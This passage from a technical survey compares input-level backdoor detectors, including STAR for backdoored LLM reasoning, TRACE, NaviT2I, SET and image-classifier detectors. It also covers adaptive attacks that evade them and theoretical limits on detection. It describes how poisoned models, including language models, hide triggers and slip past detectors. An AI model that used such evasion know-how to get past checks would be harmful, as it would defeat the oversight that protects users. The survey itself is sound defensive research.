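If the prompt raises the probability of a token from 0.5 to 0.9, *s*ₜ is 0.59, which is less than *k*, so the total stays at zero. If the prompt then raises the probabilities of the next three tokens from 0.001 to 0.9, from 0.01 to 0.95 and from 0.005 to 0.8, their scores are 6.80, 4.55 and 5.08. Subtracting 2 from each score gives a total of 10.4, and the detector flags the response.

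Honest reasoning also depends on the prompt, because it repeats names and numbers from the question. STAR can therefore detect false steps only if they depend on the prompt more strongly, or for longer, than honest steps do. The opening tokens are especially unreliable. When Park and colleagues included them in a test on a letter-manipulation task, the AUROC fell from 0.9998 to 0.07.

The main tests covered three attacks and five sets of reasoning problems. On two models with 8 billion parameters, the AUROC was at least 0.989, and the TPR at an FPR of 5% was at least 98.9%. At an FPR of 1%, the TPR was lower on one set of arithmetic problems, at 53% to 76% on Llama 3 8B. A version of ONION performed close to chance in most of the tests because the manipulated reasoning reads naturally.

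The results for larger models do not support the paper's claim that STAR works equally well at any size. On Llama 3.3 70B, with the trigger rule in the system instructions, STAR's AUROC was 0.896 and 0.945 on the two arithmetic sets. Chain-of-Scrutiny, an existing detector that checks whether the model's reasoning is consistent, reached 0.991 and 0.997 on the same sets.

The fixed threshold of 8.5 also transfers poorly. For the same kind of attack on Qwen3 8B, the AUROC on one arithmetic set was 0.9997, but the F1 score, which combines the TPR with the share of alarms that are real, was only 0.61. The scores ranked the inputs almost perfectly, so the low F1 score means that the threshold was in the wrong place. A defender would need some clean data to choose a better one, although Park and colleagues present STAR as needing none.

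They also designed an attack that puts the false step at the start of the reasoning, before STAR starts counting. It often failed because the model no longer followed the attacker's logic, and they conclude that an attacker must choose between evading detection and succeeding. Their results on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, contradict this. On Qwen3 32B, the new attack succeeded 99.8% of the time, slightly more often than the original, and STAR caught only 25% of cases at an FPR of 5%. On Llama 3.3 70B, it succeeded 60% of the time and STAR caught almost no cases.

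STAR needs one extra pass through the model, because it can score all the tokens of a finished response together. On Llama 3 8B this took 0.21 seconds per arithmetic problem, compared with 8.95 seconds for ONION. STAR also needs the token probabilities, which many commercial services do not fully disclose. Park and colleagues expect it to work on backdoors in the weights too, but they have not tested this.

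### Objects that appear and disappear

An object detector draws a box around each object in a picture and gives it a class and a confidence score. A backdoor can make it report a person where there is only a small patch, overlook a real person, or mislabel everything in view. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced TRACE, which uses one test for objects that appear and another for objects that disappear.

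TRACE tests for false objects by changing the background. Object detectors partly rely on context, so their confidence in a car falls when the scene no longer resembles a road. Their confidence in an object produced by a trigger depends less on context and so varies less. TRACE blends the picture with each of 30 scenes at about 15% opacity and calculates how much the confidence in each object varies. A low value of *V*, the lowest variance among the objects in the picture, suggests a trigger.

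Stop signs are a problem because their uniform shape and colour make them recognizable against any background. TRACE therefore compares each object with a reference picture of its class and ignores objects that resemble the picture. This excludes real stop signs but not a patch that the model classifies as a person, since the patch does not look like one.

TRACE's other test looks for triggers that hide objects, since a hidden object has no confidence to measure. It pastes small stop signs at random positions in the picture and checks how well the model recognizes them. In a clean picture, the confidence is similar everywhere. Near a trigger that hides objects, the model fails to detect the stop sign too. If the sign covers the trigger completely, the model recognizes the sign again and may also detect the hidden object. TRACE repeats this 50 times and calculates a variance, *V*(foreground),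 from the changes in confidence and any newly detected objects. In this test, a high variance is suspicious.

The final score is

σ(*V*(foreground)) − σ(*V*), with σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᵗ)

If the variance is 0.2 in the foreground and 0.008 in the background, the score is 0.550 − 0.502 = 0.048. A clean picture with variances of 0.01 and 0.06 would score −0.013, so a threshold of zero separates the two.

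Zhang and colleagues tested TRACE against seven attacks on three types of object detector. Its average AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.91 across models and datasets. On YOLO, a widely used object detector, with everyday photographs from the MS-COCO dataset, TRACE averaged 0.90. Adapted versions of TeCo, STRIP and SCALE-UP averaged 0.58, 0.54 and 0.47. Detector Cleanse, an earlier method made for object detectors, averaged 0.66 even though it assumes that the defender knows details of the attack.

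The most difficult attack for TRACE to detect uses a combination of ordinary objects, such as a person and an umbrella, instead of an artificial trigger. TRACE's AUROC on this attack was between 0.75 and 0.85. Covering one small area may not reveal much when the trigger is a combination of real objects.

An attacker who knows TRACE can train the model to give similar variances with and without the trigger. With a moderate penalty, a trigger that hides objects still worked 75% of the time, while TRACE's AUROC fell to 0.58. This attack is a serious threat because it usually works and mostly escapes detection, though Zhang and colleagues emphasize its loss of success. TRACE is also too slow for most live video, because with 30 backgrounds and 50 rounds of pasting, the model has to process each picture about 80 extra times.

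### Finding the word that changes the picture

A text-to-image model such as Stable Diffusion starts with random noise and removes a little of it at each of about 50 steps, using the prompt to guide every step. A backdoor may replace the whole picture or only its style, one object or a small area.

Detectors that look for a stable output fail against triggers that change only part of the picture. If a trigger puts a logo in the corner, for example, replacing "dog" with "horse" in the prompt still changes most of the picture, just as it would without the trigger. UFID, an earlier detector, generates pictures from several altered versions of a prompt and measures how similar they are, but such a trigger has little effect on that similarity.

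Zhai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation*, look inside the model instead. Their detector, NaviT2I, leaves out one token at a time, much like ONION, but measures the effect on the model's activations. It replaces token *k* of the prompt *c* with an empty token, which gives the altered prompt *c*ₖ, and calculates

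*V*ₖ = δ(*c*, *c*ₖ) / *D*(*c*, *c*ₖ)

δ is the total change in activations over the model's layers, and *D* is the distance between the two prompts after the text encoder has turned them into numbers. Dividing by *D* allows for the fact that some words change the meaning more than others. NaviT2I skips very common words such as "the".

The prompt's score is the largest *V*ₖ divided by the average of the others, leaving out the top quarter. If six tokens have the values 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 4.0, the average of the lowest four is 1.0 and the score is 4. If the largest value were 1.3 instead of 4.0, the score would be 1.3.

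NaviT2I measures activations only at the first step. Zhai and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the prompt's influence on a step shrinks rapidly as the noise disappears. When they switched between a clean prompt and one containing the trigger during generation, the image followed the prompt used for the early steps, even when the other prompt guided most of the process.

NaviT2I averaged an AUROC of 0.963 across eight attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with 1,000 captions per attack, half of them containing the trigger. UFID averaged 0.693, and the better version of T2IShield, which looks for tokens whose attention patterns have become too similar, averaged 0.780. NaviT2I took 1.2 seconds per prompt, compared with 7.5 for T2IShield and 33 for UFID. Its lowest AUROCs were 0.897 for a whole-sentence trigger and 0.855 for EvilEdit, which is triggered by the phrase "beautiful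 cat".

The default threshold is only 1.2 standard deviations above the average clean score. If clean scores followed a normal distribution, as the method assumes, this threshold would flag about 11.5% of clean prompts.

Zhai and colleagues also tried to build a backdoor triggered by a biblical writing style, which has no single suspicious token. It worked on only 28.5% of prompts containing the trigger, so they did not count it as a success and left better versions to future work. A later attack, IBA, made a sentence's grammatical structure work as the trigger by planting the backdoor in the text encoder.

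### Scaling the link between words and picture

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, developed a detector called SET for triggers like IBA's. It alters cross-attention, the part of the model through which the prompt guides the picture. At each position in the picture, cross-attention gives every token a score, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average of the tokens' values. SET multiplies the scores *S* by a factor λ before this conversion:

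*R*(λ) = softmax(λ*S*)*V*

The softmax function turns scores into weights, and *V* holds the tokens' values. The larger λ is, the more the weight concentrates on the highest-scoring token. The detector measures the mean squared difference between *R*(λ) and the unaltered *R*(1).

An example with two tokens, whose values are 1 and 0, shows how the effect depends on the original scores. With scores of 2 and 1, *R* is 0.73. It rises to almost 1 for λ = 7 and falls to 0.55 for λ = 0.2, giving squared differences of 0.072 and 0.033. With scores of 5 and 1, *R* is already 0.98, and the squared differences are 0.0003 and 0.085, a pattern that is easy to tell from the first.

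SET uses five factors between 0.2 and 20 and measures the differences in several layers over the first five steps. A small neural network, trained on 1,000 clean prompts, condenses these numbers so that most clean prompts lie close to a common centre *c*. If *z*(*x*) is the condensed result for prompt *x*, the score is

*s*(*x*) = ‖*z*(*x*) − *c*‖²

Training also sets a radius around the centre, and the detector flags prompts that lie outside it. Measuring distance in every direction helps because stamped prompts react more strongly than clean ones under some attacks and less strongly under others.

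The paper supports the method with a theorem. When λ is close to 1, the average squared difference is approximately Γ(λ − 1)², where Γ depends on the type of prompt. If Γ differs between clean and stamped prompts, so do their averages. But the theorem assumes this difference and does not prove that a backdoor causes it. It also concerns averages and very small changes, whereas SET classifies single prompts and uses factors as large as 20.

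The table gives the AUROC on Stable Diffusion 1.4. DAA-S is a detector that tracks how attention develops from step to step.

| Attack | Trigger | T2IShield | UFID | DAA-S | NaviT2I | SET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | look-alike character | 0.999 | 0.374 | 0.960 | 0.999 | 0.996 |
| VillanDiffusion | added word | 0.961 | 0.999 | 0.820 | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| BadT2I | added character or sentence | 0.998 | 0.287 | 0.973 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
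| EvilEdit | ordinary phrase | 0.450 | 0.490 | 0.766 | 0.708 | 0.834 |
| IBA | grammatical structure | 0.055 | 0.137 | 0.783 | 0.549 | 0.929 |
| Average | | 0.693 | 0.457 | 0.860 | 0.850 | 0.951 |

NaviT2I does little better than guessing on IBA, as expected for a method that looks for a single unusual token. T2IShield and UFID tend to rank clean prompts as more suspicious than triggered ones. SET does much better, but the radius it learns as a cutoff separates the prompts less well than its score allows. On a test set where half the prompts carried the trigger, it classified only 64.9% of IBA prompts correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

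These comparisons depend heavily on how researchers set up the attacks. T2IShield has an AUROC of 0.998 against BadT2I in this table, but Zhai and colleagues measured 0.621 and 0.707 for the same version of T2IShield against two forms of that attack.

SET is also sensitive to its settings, so the published ones may not suit another model. Its average AUROC of 0.951 with 1,000 clean prompts fell to 0.618 with 800 and 0.445 with 1,200, then rose to 0.701 with 1,500. Measuring over three steps instead of five gave 0.420, and seven steps gave 0.683. Li and colleagues suggest that extra clean prompts can make the normal region too large, but that does not explain why performance rises again at 1,500.

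## How the detectors compare, and which attacks they miss

Three papers tested STRIP against the same two attacks on CIFAR-10. Against BadNets, Guo and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.99, Xian and colleagues 1.00, and Hou and colleagues 0.93. Against WaNet, they measured 0.48, 0.39 and 0.47 respectively, which is no better than guessing. A detector's score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which attack it was tested against.

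The table combines the three papers' AUROCs on CIFAR-10, all from ResNets. Where their values differ, it gives the lowest and highest. SCM is the Mahalanobis score of Xian and colleagues. A dash marks a test missing from all three papers.

| Attack | Trigger | STRIP | SCALE-UP | TeCo | IBD-PSC | SCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | small patch | 0.93–1.00 | 0.96–0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
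| PhysicalBA | patch that survives shifting and rescaling | 0.88–0.97 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.97 | – |
| Label-consistent | patches; poisoned training images keep their labels | 0.67–0.94 | 0.94–0.95 | 0.82 | 0.98 | – |
| Narcissus | computed noise; poisoned training images keep their labels | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.94 | – |
| Blend | faint overlay | 0.45–0.61 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| WaNet | slight warping | 0.39–0.48 | 0.67–0.93 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
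| BATT | rotation | 0.45 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 1.00 | – |
| BPP | coarser colours | 0.33 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.99 | – |
| Dynamic | pattern generated for each image | 0.84–0.96 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| ISSBA | invisible noise that differs for each image | 0.36–0.68 | 0.94–0.95 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| TaCT | source-specific patch | 0.43–0.68 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Adaptive Patch | patches that leave few traces in the activations | 0.76–0.86 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
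| SRA | attacker replaces a strip of a finished model | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.98 | – |

IBD-PSC is the most consistent, with at least 0.94 in every row, but all of its values come from its own developers. TeCo has only two values below 0.8. STRIP is reliable only against the simplest patches.

The results also depend on the images. Hou and colleagues repeated seven of these tests on larger photographs in 200 classes. Against Dynamic, SCALE-UP fell from 0.97 to 0.32 and STRIP from 0.96 to 0.53. TeCo improved from 0.68 to 0.96 against Blend but fell from 0.91 to 0.69 against BATT. Only IBD-PSC stayed above 0.96 throughout.

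### Which assumption failed

STRIP relies on a trigger working on any image, but TaCT's trigger is source-specific. Guo and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.97 for SCALE-UP on a source-specific trigger, but Hou and colleagues measured 0.61 on TaCT, and neither paper explains the difference. Scores that measure distance from clean activations rely on stamped inputs having unusual activations. Two simpler distance scores that Xian and colleagues tested had AUROCs of only 0.45 and 0.37 on TaCT.

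STRIP misses sample-specific triggers that depend on the image carrying them, such as ISSBA's hidden noise. Other triggers that vary between images may still work after blending, which could explain STRIP's good results against Dynamic in the table. But those results conflict with the tests of Beatrix, where STRIP detected only about a fifth of images with generated triggers.

STRIP, SCALE-UP and TeCo all score below 0.7 on CIFAR-10 against Blend, an attack from 2017 that uses a faint overlay as its trigger. All three detectors alter the image and rely on how the trigger responds. STRIP blends the input with other images, which dilutes the overlay, and SCALE-UP brightens the input, which can push the overlay past white. TeCo needs the trigger to resist some corruptions much better than others, and Blend's overlay may not do that because it covers the whole picture. IBD-PSC and SCM don't alter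 the image, and they detect Blend well.

SRA defeats STRIP and SCALE-UP even though its trigger is not disguised to evade them. The small network that SRA inserts responds only to the trigger, so a diluted or brightened trigger may fail to activate it.

A broader problem is that a backdoor can respond to a feature that some genuine images already have. Most detectors assume that a stamped input contains something a clean input would not, or that the model reacts to it abnormally. *DetectViT* lists such attacks as a shared limitation of existing test-time detectors. None of the attacks in the table uses an ordinary object or scene as its trigger, so the high scores there are no evidence about this case. Results from other tasks suggest that such triggers are hard to detect. TRACE, the detector for object-detection models, did worst when the trigger was a combination of ordinary objects, and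 text detectors struggled when the trigger was ordinary grammar or a writing style.

### Results on vision transformers

The DetectViT paper compares its detector with five others on models that contain vision transformers. This report has not yet described three of the five. PatchProc alters patches of the image and looks for label changes. DeDe uses a separately trained network to find images that the encoder represents abnormally. BackdoorIDS hides more and more of an image and groups the resulting representations. The table gives each detector's TPR and FPR.

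| Detector | BadViT | TrojViT | BadCLIP | BadVision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCo | 78% / 62% | 55% / 52% | 99% / 40% | – |
| SCALE-UP | 89% / 31% | 85% / 42% | 92% / 65% | – |
| PatchProc | 91% / 18% | 88% / 21% | 87% / 27% | – |
| DeDe | 64% / 23% | 50% / 26% | 55% / 28% | 7% / 30% |
| BackdoorIDS | 81% / 10% | 5% / 11% | 93% / 17% | 96% / 16% |
| DetectViT | 100% / 1.6% | 91% / 5.9% | 100% / 0.2% | 96% / 3.0% |

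TeCo flagged 40% to 62% of clean images and SCALE-UP 31% to 65%, far too many for a filter on live traffic. A better threshold would help in some cases. TeCo's AUROC against BadCLIP was 0.89, so it ranked the images fairly well but used a poor threshold. Against TrojViT its AUROC was 0.51, which is close to chance, so no threshold would have made it useful.

The first three detectors cannot run on BadVision, because the LLaVA model it attacks generates text instead of choosing a label. DeDe and BackdoorIDS can, but they use the encoder's output, so they are unlikely to detect TrojViT, whose backdoor is in the final classification stage. On TrojViT, BackdoorIDS flagged clean images more often than stamped ones.

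The attacks were specific to models with vision transformers, so both the architecture and the trigger changed in these tests. TeCo and SCALE-UP therefore may not fail on every transformer. However, TeCo's lowest AUROC in its original tests was also on a small transformer.

### What a high AUROC can hide

AUROC pools all clean images, so a detector can score well overall even if it performs much worse on one class than on the rest. For example, SCALE-UP falsely flagged 54% to 94% of clean target-class images when Hou and colleagues tested it on eight CIFAR-10 backdoors.

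IBD-PSC usually did much better, but with WaNet it flagged 69% of clean target-class images and 8% of other clean images. Its AUROC for WaNet was still 0.984 because the target class makes up only a tenth of the test images. With Blend and ISSBA, it flagged 17% to 18% of clean target-class images and less than 3% of other clean images. With the remaining five attacks, it flagged less than 5% of clean target-class images.

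If the target class of a traffic-sign model is a particular speed limit, a filter with a 69% FPR on that class would reject most genuine signs showing that limit, even though its overall FPR might look tolerable. A defender with enough clean images of every class can detect this problem by measuring the FPR for each class. An unusually high FPR in one class might hint at the attacker's target, although SCALE-UP's FPR also differs between classes for reasons unrelated to an attack.

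Hou and colleagues also built a version of IBD-PSC that counts unchanged labels instead of averaging confidence. On the BadNets model, it flagged 9.8% of clean images outside the target class, compared with 1.9% for the standard version. Part of IBD-PSC's advantage over SCALE-UP therefore comes from using the model's probabilities, which an online service may not give its customers. With WaNet, the label-based version flagged 81% of clean target-class images.

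A detector can rank inputs well but classify them poorly if its threshold is badly chosen. TeCo's AUROC against BATT on CIFAR-10 was 0.914, but its F1 score was 0.673. Flagging every image in a test set with equal numbers of clean and stamped images would give an F1 score of 0.667. Weaknesses are even more visible at a low FPR. Kou and colleagues used a vision-language model to judge GUI agents' steps and set its threshold for a 1% FPR. It caught 48% of the steps with a pop-up trigger and at most 2.8% of those with any other trigger.

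### When some classes are rare

Most of these tests use the same number of images for each class, but real data often contain many examples of some classes and few of others. *RPP* tested detectors on CIFAR-10 with nine rare classes and one common class, which was the attacker's target. The next table gives the average TPR and FPR over ten attacks, calculated from the paper's individual results. RPP's own detector, in the last row, adds random noise to an image and measures how much the model's probabilities change.

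| Detector | Common class twice as large | Common class 100 times as large |
|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 51% / 20% | 24% / 21% |
| SCALE-UP | 74% / 33% | 53% / 29% |
| TED | 88% / 12% | 60% / 19% |
| IBD-PSC | 87% / 13% | 63% / 19% |
| RPP | 91% / 11% | 71% / 13% |

*TED++* describes IBD-PSC and TED as the most effective recent detectors, and they also did best of the four older methods here. Both still missed more than a third of stamped images under severe class imbalance. A model trained on imbalanced data tends to favour the common class even without a trigger, so its responses to clean and stamped images become harder to tell apart. On MNIST, SCALE-UP's false positive rate rose from 18% to 84% as the common class grew from twice to 100 times the size of the others.

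The comparison has two weaknesses as evidence about test-time detection. The detectors were tested on images the model had already trained on. RPP also averaged FPRs of 11% and 13%, although its developers aimed for about 5% and their theorem allows about 6% with 100 clean reference images.

### Running time

The number of extra predictions per input roughly indicates how much computation a detector needs. Detectors that read activations or attention make none, BaDExpert makes two, SCALE-UP and IBD-PSC make five each, TeCo makes up to 75, and STRIP makes up to 100.

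DetectViT's developers timed six detectors on one graphics card. Across the three attacks that all six could process, the average time per image was:

| Detector | Seconds per image |
|---|---|
| TeCo | 1.8–4.3 |
| PatchProc | 0.67–0.83 |
| BackdoorIDS | 0.17–0.26 |
| DeDe | 0.02–0.10 |
| SCALE-UP | 0.02–0.07 |
| DetectViT | 0.01–0.02 |

TeCo is slow partly because it has to create the blurred and otherwise corrupted copies before the model processes them. DeDe's figure leaves out the initial training of its extra network. DetectViT's figure includes the ordinary prediction, which the system has to make anyway, so the time it adds is less than the figure suggests.

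The original timings for IBD-PSC are hard to compare with these, because its developers ran the scaled copies in parallel on separate machines.

### Attackers who know the detector

When Guo and colleagues designed a BadNets backdoor to evade SCALE-UP, the detector's AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.47. They suggest adding a little random noise to the images as a remedy. The noise often stopped this backdoor but had little effect on the ordinary attack, so a defender would need both SCALE-UP and the noise. An attacker who knew this could prepare for both.

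IBD-PSC performed well in most of its developers' tests. Its AUROC fell to 0.82 in one WaNet setting, but there the attack succeeded only 81% of the time, and the model's accuracy on clean images was 88%, about six points below that of a model without a backdoor. A user who knew what accuracy to expect might notice the drop.

The DetectViT paper concludes that attackers cannot suppress the warning signs it relies on without destroying the attack. Its results for BadViT support this, since the adapted model remained fully detectable and its clean accuracy fell from 83% to 41%. But DetectViT caught none of the stamped images in an adapted version of the BadVision attack on LLaVA, and the quality of ordinary image captions hardly changed. Adaptation lowered that attack's success rate from 99% to 35%, but an attacker who can submit several images may need only one success. A stronger adaptation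 reduced the success rate to 11%, again without any detections.

An adapted BadCLIP attack also evaded detection on all but 0.3% of stamped images and succeeded 15% of the time, without reducing the model's clean accuracy. Evading detection made these attacks considerably weaker, but they still sometimes succeeded.

In its developers' tests on CIFAR-10 with balanced classes, RPP caught 99.7% of the stamped images from one adaptive attack and 90% from another. When the largest class was 200 times the size of the smallest, it caught 47% and 60%, respectively. Attackers who knew how the detector worked also evaded Beatrix, BaDExpert, TRACE and STAR in some of the tests described earlier.

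In nearly all these cases, the people who designed the detector also designed the attack on it. When their attack fails, an attacker with more time or more interest in succeeding might still find one that works.

### How far the tests can be trusted

In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed how researchers evaluate backdoor defences. They read 183 papers, mostly from nine leading conferences, and ran more than 3,000 experiments. Their review covers defences at every stage, so its percentages do not describe input-level detectors alone.

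More than 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, while only about 20% of the papers used the more demanding ImageNet-1K. BadNets and Blend were the most common attacks, and the newest of the five most popular attacks was from 2021. About 58% of the papers considered an adaptive attacker, and only about 5% reported running time. STRIP was the second most popular defence to compare against, so a new method often gets credit for beating a 2019 detector with well-known weaknesses.

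Poisoning rates also vary between studies. Abad and colleagues found that 1% and 5% were the most common, but Hou and colleagues used 10% in their main tests, and Guo and colleagues poisoned enough data for attacks to succeed at least 98% of the time. A high rate can help detectors that rely on the model overfitting to the trigger. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned by WaNet, SCALE-UP's AUROC was 0.47, while IBD-PSC reached 0.95 and TeCo 1.00. In this test, Hou and colleagues counted only images with the trigger that fooled the model, so SCALE-UP was missing attacks that worked.

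Detectors also tend to do better when their own developers test them. SCALE-UP's AUROC against WaNet on CIFAR-10 was 0.925 in its original paper but 0.672 in the paper that introduced IBD-PSC. Researchers have little reason to tune a competing detector carefully, but the attacks may also have differed. Hou and colleagues found a similar gap for another detector and suspected that its developers had used WaNet without its "noise mode". That could also explain the gap for SCALE-UP.

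Abad and colleagues had no detector of their own to promote. They tested SCALE-UP and BaDExpert on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, and averaged the results over several attacks and four networks. The share of stamped images that still reached the target class depended on how much of the training data was poisoned:

| Training data poisoned | With SCALE-UP | With BaDExpert |
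|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 49% | 67% |
| 1% | 62% | 74% |
| 5% | 78% | 88% |
| 20% | 84% | 99% |

Part of the increase comes from the attacks themselves, which succeed more often with more poisoned data. Even so, the results are far worse than those in the BaDExpert paper, where the detector reduced the average attack success rate to 5% on CIFAR-10. SCALE-UP also appeared to reduce accuracy a lot. On models without a backdoor, average clean accuracy was 62% with SCALE-UP and 82% with BaDExpert. These figures would be consistent with SCALE-UP wrongly flagging about a quarter of clean images, if each false alarm counted as an error.

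The methods may still be able to work on CIFAR-100 despite their low scores. Abad and colleagues used each defence's default settings, which they acknowledge probably underestimated several of them. BaDExpert seems especially likely to have been underestimated, since its developers needed very different learning rates for different networks. But a defender without stamped images cannot easily tune a detector, so the default settings may be a fair guide to what an inexperienced user would get.

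Results also vary by chance. Abad and colleagues repeated one BadNets test ten times with each defence. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but the attack's success rate fluctuated strongly for more than half, so a small lead in a single run is weak evidence that one detector is better than another.

Some published figures also contain errors. Hou and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.731 for SCALE-UP over the first seven attacks they tested on CIFAR-10, but the seven values average 0.874, slightly above TeCo's 0.867. In their test with 0.5% of the data poisoned by WaNet, they report a TPR of 79.1%, an FPR of 86.4% and an AUROC of 0.936 for IBD-PSC. These cannot all be right, because the TPR never falls as the FPR rises. The TPR could be at most 79.1% up to an FPR of 86.4% and at most 100% beyond that, so the AUROC could be at most 0.864 × 0.791 + 0.136 × 1, or about 0.82.

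## What theory says about the limits of detection

Attackers have found ways around nearly every detector described so far, usually by breaking the assumption it relies on. Researchers have therefore asked whether any detector could work against every backdoor, and have proved several limits, some on model-level detection and others on input-level detection. The difference matters because, in input-level detection, the trigger is present in the input being checked whenever the attacker uses it.

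### Detection that assumes nothing about the attacker

*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* considers a model trained on *N* samples. The samples normally come from a clean distribution *P*, but an attacker may replace some of them with samples from another distribution, *Q*. The detector receives the trained weights and some extra clean samples, and has to decide whether an attacker replaced any training samples. Its error rate is the average of its miss rate and its false positive rate, so random guessing gives an error rate of 50%.

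The result depends on the size of the alphabet, which is the set of all samples that could occur. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 whole numbers from 0 to 255, so the alphabet of CIFAR-10 images has 256³⁰⁷² members, nearly all of which look like static.

The paper considers only attacks whose samples differ clearly from clean ones. The total variation distance between *P* and *Q* must be at least 1 − β, where a distance of 1 means that the two distributions do not overlap at all. Even so, with an infinite alphabet, every detector faces some combination of clean data and attack against which it does no better than guessing. With a finite alphabet of *K* samples, an error rate of α requires a training set of at least about

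√(β*K* ln(1/(2α)))

samples. This limit holds even for a detector that can inspect the training data and knows the clean distribution exactly.

The proof resembles the birthday problem. Suppose there are a billion possible samples and clean data are equally likely to be any of them. The attacker secretly picks a random list of a million and draws every poisoned sample from it. The list covers only 0.1% of the possible samples, so the clean and poisoned distributions are far apart. But 100 samples from the list look exactly like 100 clean samples unless one of them repeats, and the chance of a repeat is about 0.5%. Averaged over all possible lists, a detector can be right at most 50.25% of the time, so there is at least one list on which it does no better than that.

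For an error rate of 10% with β = 0.001, the formula requires at least 10⁹⁴² training images for MNIST and 10³⁶⁹⁷ for CIFAR-10, whose training set has 50,000 images. For Iris, a small table of flower measurements, it requires only about 59 samples.

Detection is possible when the alphabet (the set of possible samples) is very small, because a detector can compare how often each sample appears with how often it should. If there are ten possible samples and the attacker poisons a tenth of the data, another theorem in the paper guarantees an error rate below 10% with about 26,600 training samples.

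These theorems concern the model and its training data, but a corollary extends the impossibility result to a detector that also receives one test input and must decide whether that input is stamped. With an infinite alphabet, there are always attacks that keep the error rate at or above the probability that a clean model receives a clean input or the probability that a trojaned model receives a stamped one, whichever is smaller. If each happens half the time, the detector can do no better than guess. If stamped inputs make up a tenth of all cases, the minimum error rate is 10%, which a detector can reach by never flagging an input. The corollary gives no limit when the defender already knows that the model is trojaned, although the birthday argument seems to work there too.

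The proof uses very unusual data. Real photographs make up a tiny part of the alphabet. The definition also doesn't require the attacker's samples to change the model's predictions. The paper partly answers this objection with a toy example in which the backdoor does have an effect. The data are points in a plane, and the detector measures them along one direction. The attacker swaps the labels of half the 150 points and shifts those points without changing the distribution of the measurements. The classifier's decision boundary moves, but the detector finds nothing unusual.

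The paper stresses that detection can still work in specific settings and cites methods that work there. It concludes that a detector has to assume something about the data or the attack.

### Recognizing the trigger when it arrives

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study input-level detection directly. They define it as a game about functions that answer 0 or 1 to a string of bits:

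1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function *f* from a given class of functions.
2. Chance picks the trigger *t*, an input drawn from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *g* from the same class. It must give a different answer from *f* on the trigger, but it may differ from *f* on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *g* with the trigger, each with a probability of 50%, and has to decide which it is.

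The defender can read the function's full description and run it on random inputs. A class of functions is defendable if the defender has a strategy that wins with high probability against every attacker.

The defender has a chance only because the attacker has to choose *f* before knowing the trigger. For example, suppose every function under consideration returns 1 on exactly one input and 0 on all others. An attacker who knew the trigger in advance could choose an *f* that returns 1 only on the trigger, and a *g* that returns 1 only on some other random input. Whether given *f* or *g*, the defender would then see the same thing, a function that returns 1 on a single input and, separately, an unrelated random input to test.

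Christiano and colleagues prove that, with unlimited computing time, the defender can win almost every time if and only if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension of the class. The VC dimension, a measure of flexibility, is the largest number of inputs on which the functions in the class can produce every possible combination of answers.

The winning strategy is to relearn the function from a small sample. The defender runs the function on random inputs, learns a new function from the answers and uses it to predict the answer for the suspicious input. The defender repeats this many times with fresh samples and flags the input if most predictions disagree with the function's own answer. If each sample has about 1/(5ε) inputs, at most one in five samples contains an input on which *f* and *g* differ, so the backdoor doesn't affect most of the new functions. If the function class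 is very flexible, a sample this small is not enough to predict the right answer.

This strategy can take exponential time, but it is efficient for any class that is efficiently learnable in the standard sense, so every such class is also efficiently defendable. Some classes are efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable, and defence is sometimes much faster than learning.

### A small example with decision trees

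A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. A leaf's depth is the number of bits checked to reach it. Suppose all 20-bit inputs are equally likely, the trees have at most 16 leaves, and the backdoor may change the answer for at most 1 in 25,600 inputs.

The original tree returns the first bit, so both of its leaves have depth 1. After learning the trigger, the attacker builds a tree that compares the first 15 bits of the input with those of the trigger. If all 15 match, it gives the wrong answer, and otherwise it returns the first bit. This tree has 16 leaves and changes the answer for 1 in 32,768 inputs, so it satisfies the rules. But the trigger reaches a leaf at depth 15, so a defender who flags every input that reaches depth 8 or more will catch it.

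The same rule works against any other attack in this example. A leaf at depth 8 or more receives at most 1 in 256 random inputs. Even if all 16 leaves were that deep, together they would receive at most 6.25% of random inputs, so the false positive rate cannot exceed 6.25%.

The attacker cannot avoid the rule by using a shallow leaf. The backdoor changes the answer for every input that shares the trigger's leaf in both trees. If those leaves have depths *a* and *b*, these inputs make up at least 2^−(*a* + *b*) of all inputs. To stay within the limit of 1 in 25,600, the two depths must add up to at least 15, so at least one leaf has depth 8 or more. If the leaf in the backdoored tree is that deep, the defender catches the trigger. If only the leaf in the original tree is that deep, the defender may miss the trigger, but a random trigger lands that deep at most 6.25% of the time.

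Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it examines how the function reached its answer. It needs only one run of the tree. Detectors that read activations are similar in that they also look for unusual steps on the way to a prediction.

Looking for unusual steps does not always work. The paper gives an example of a logical formula, built from AND and OR gates, whose backdoor changes the answer on exactly one input. On random inputs, each gate receives every possible combination of signals at least one-eighth of the time, so a detector that checked each gate separately would find nothing rare about the trigger. An equivalent formula does contain a rare signal, so a defender might have to rewrite the formula before checking the gates.

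### Circuits that hide the trigger from the defender

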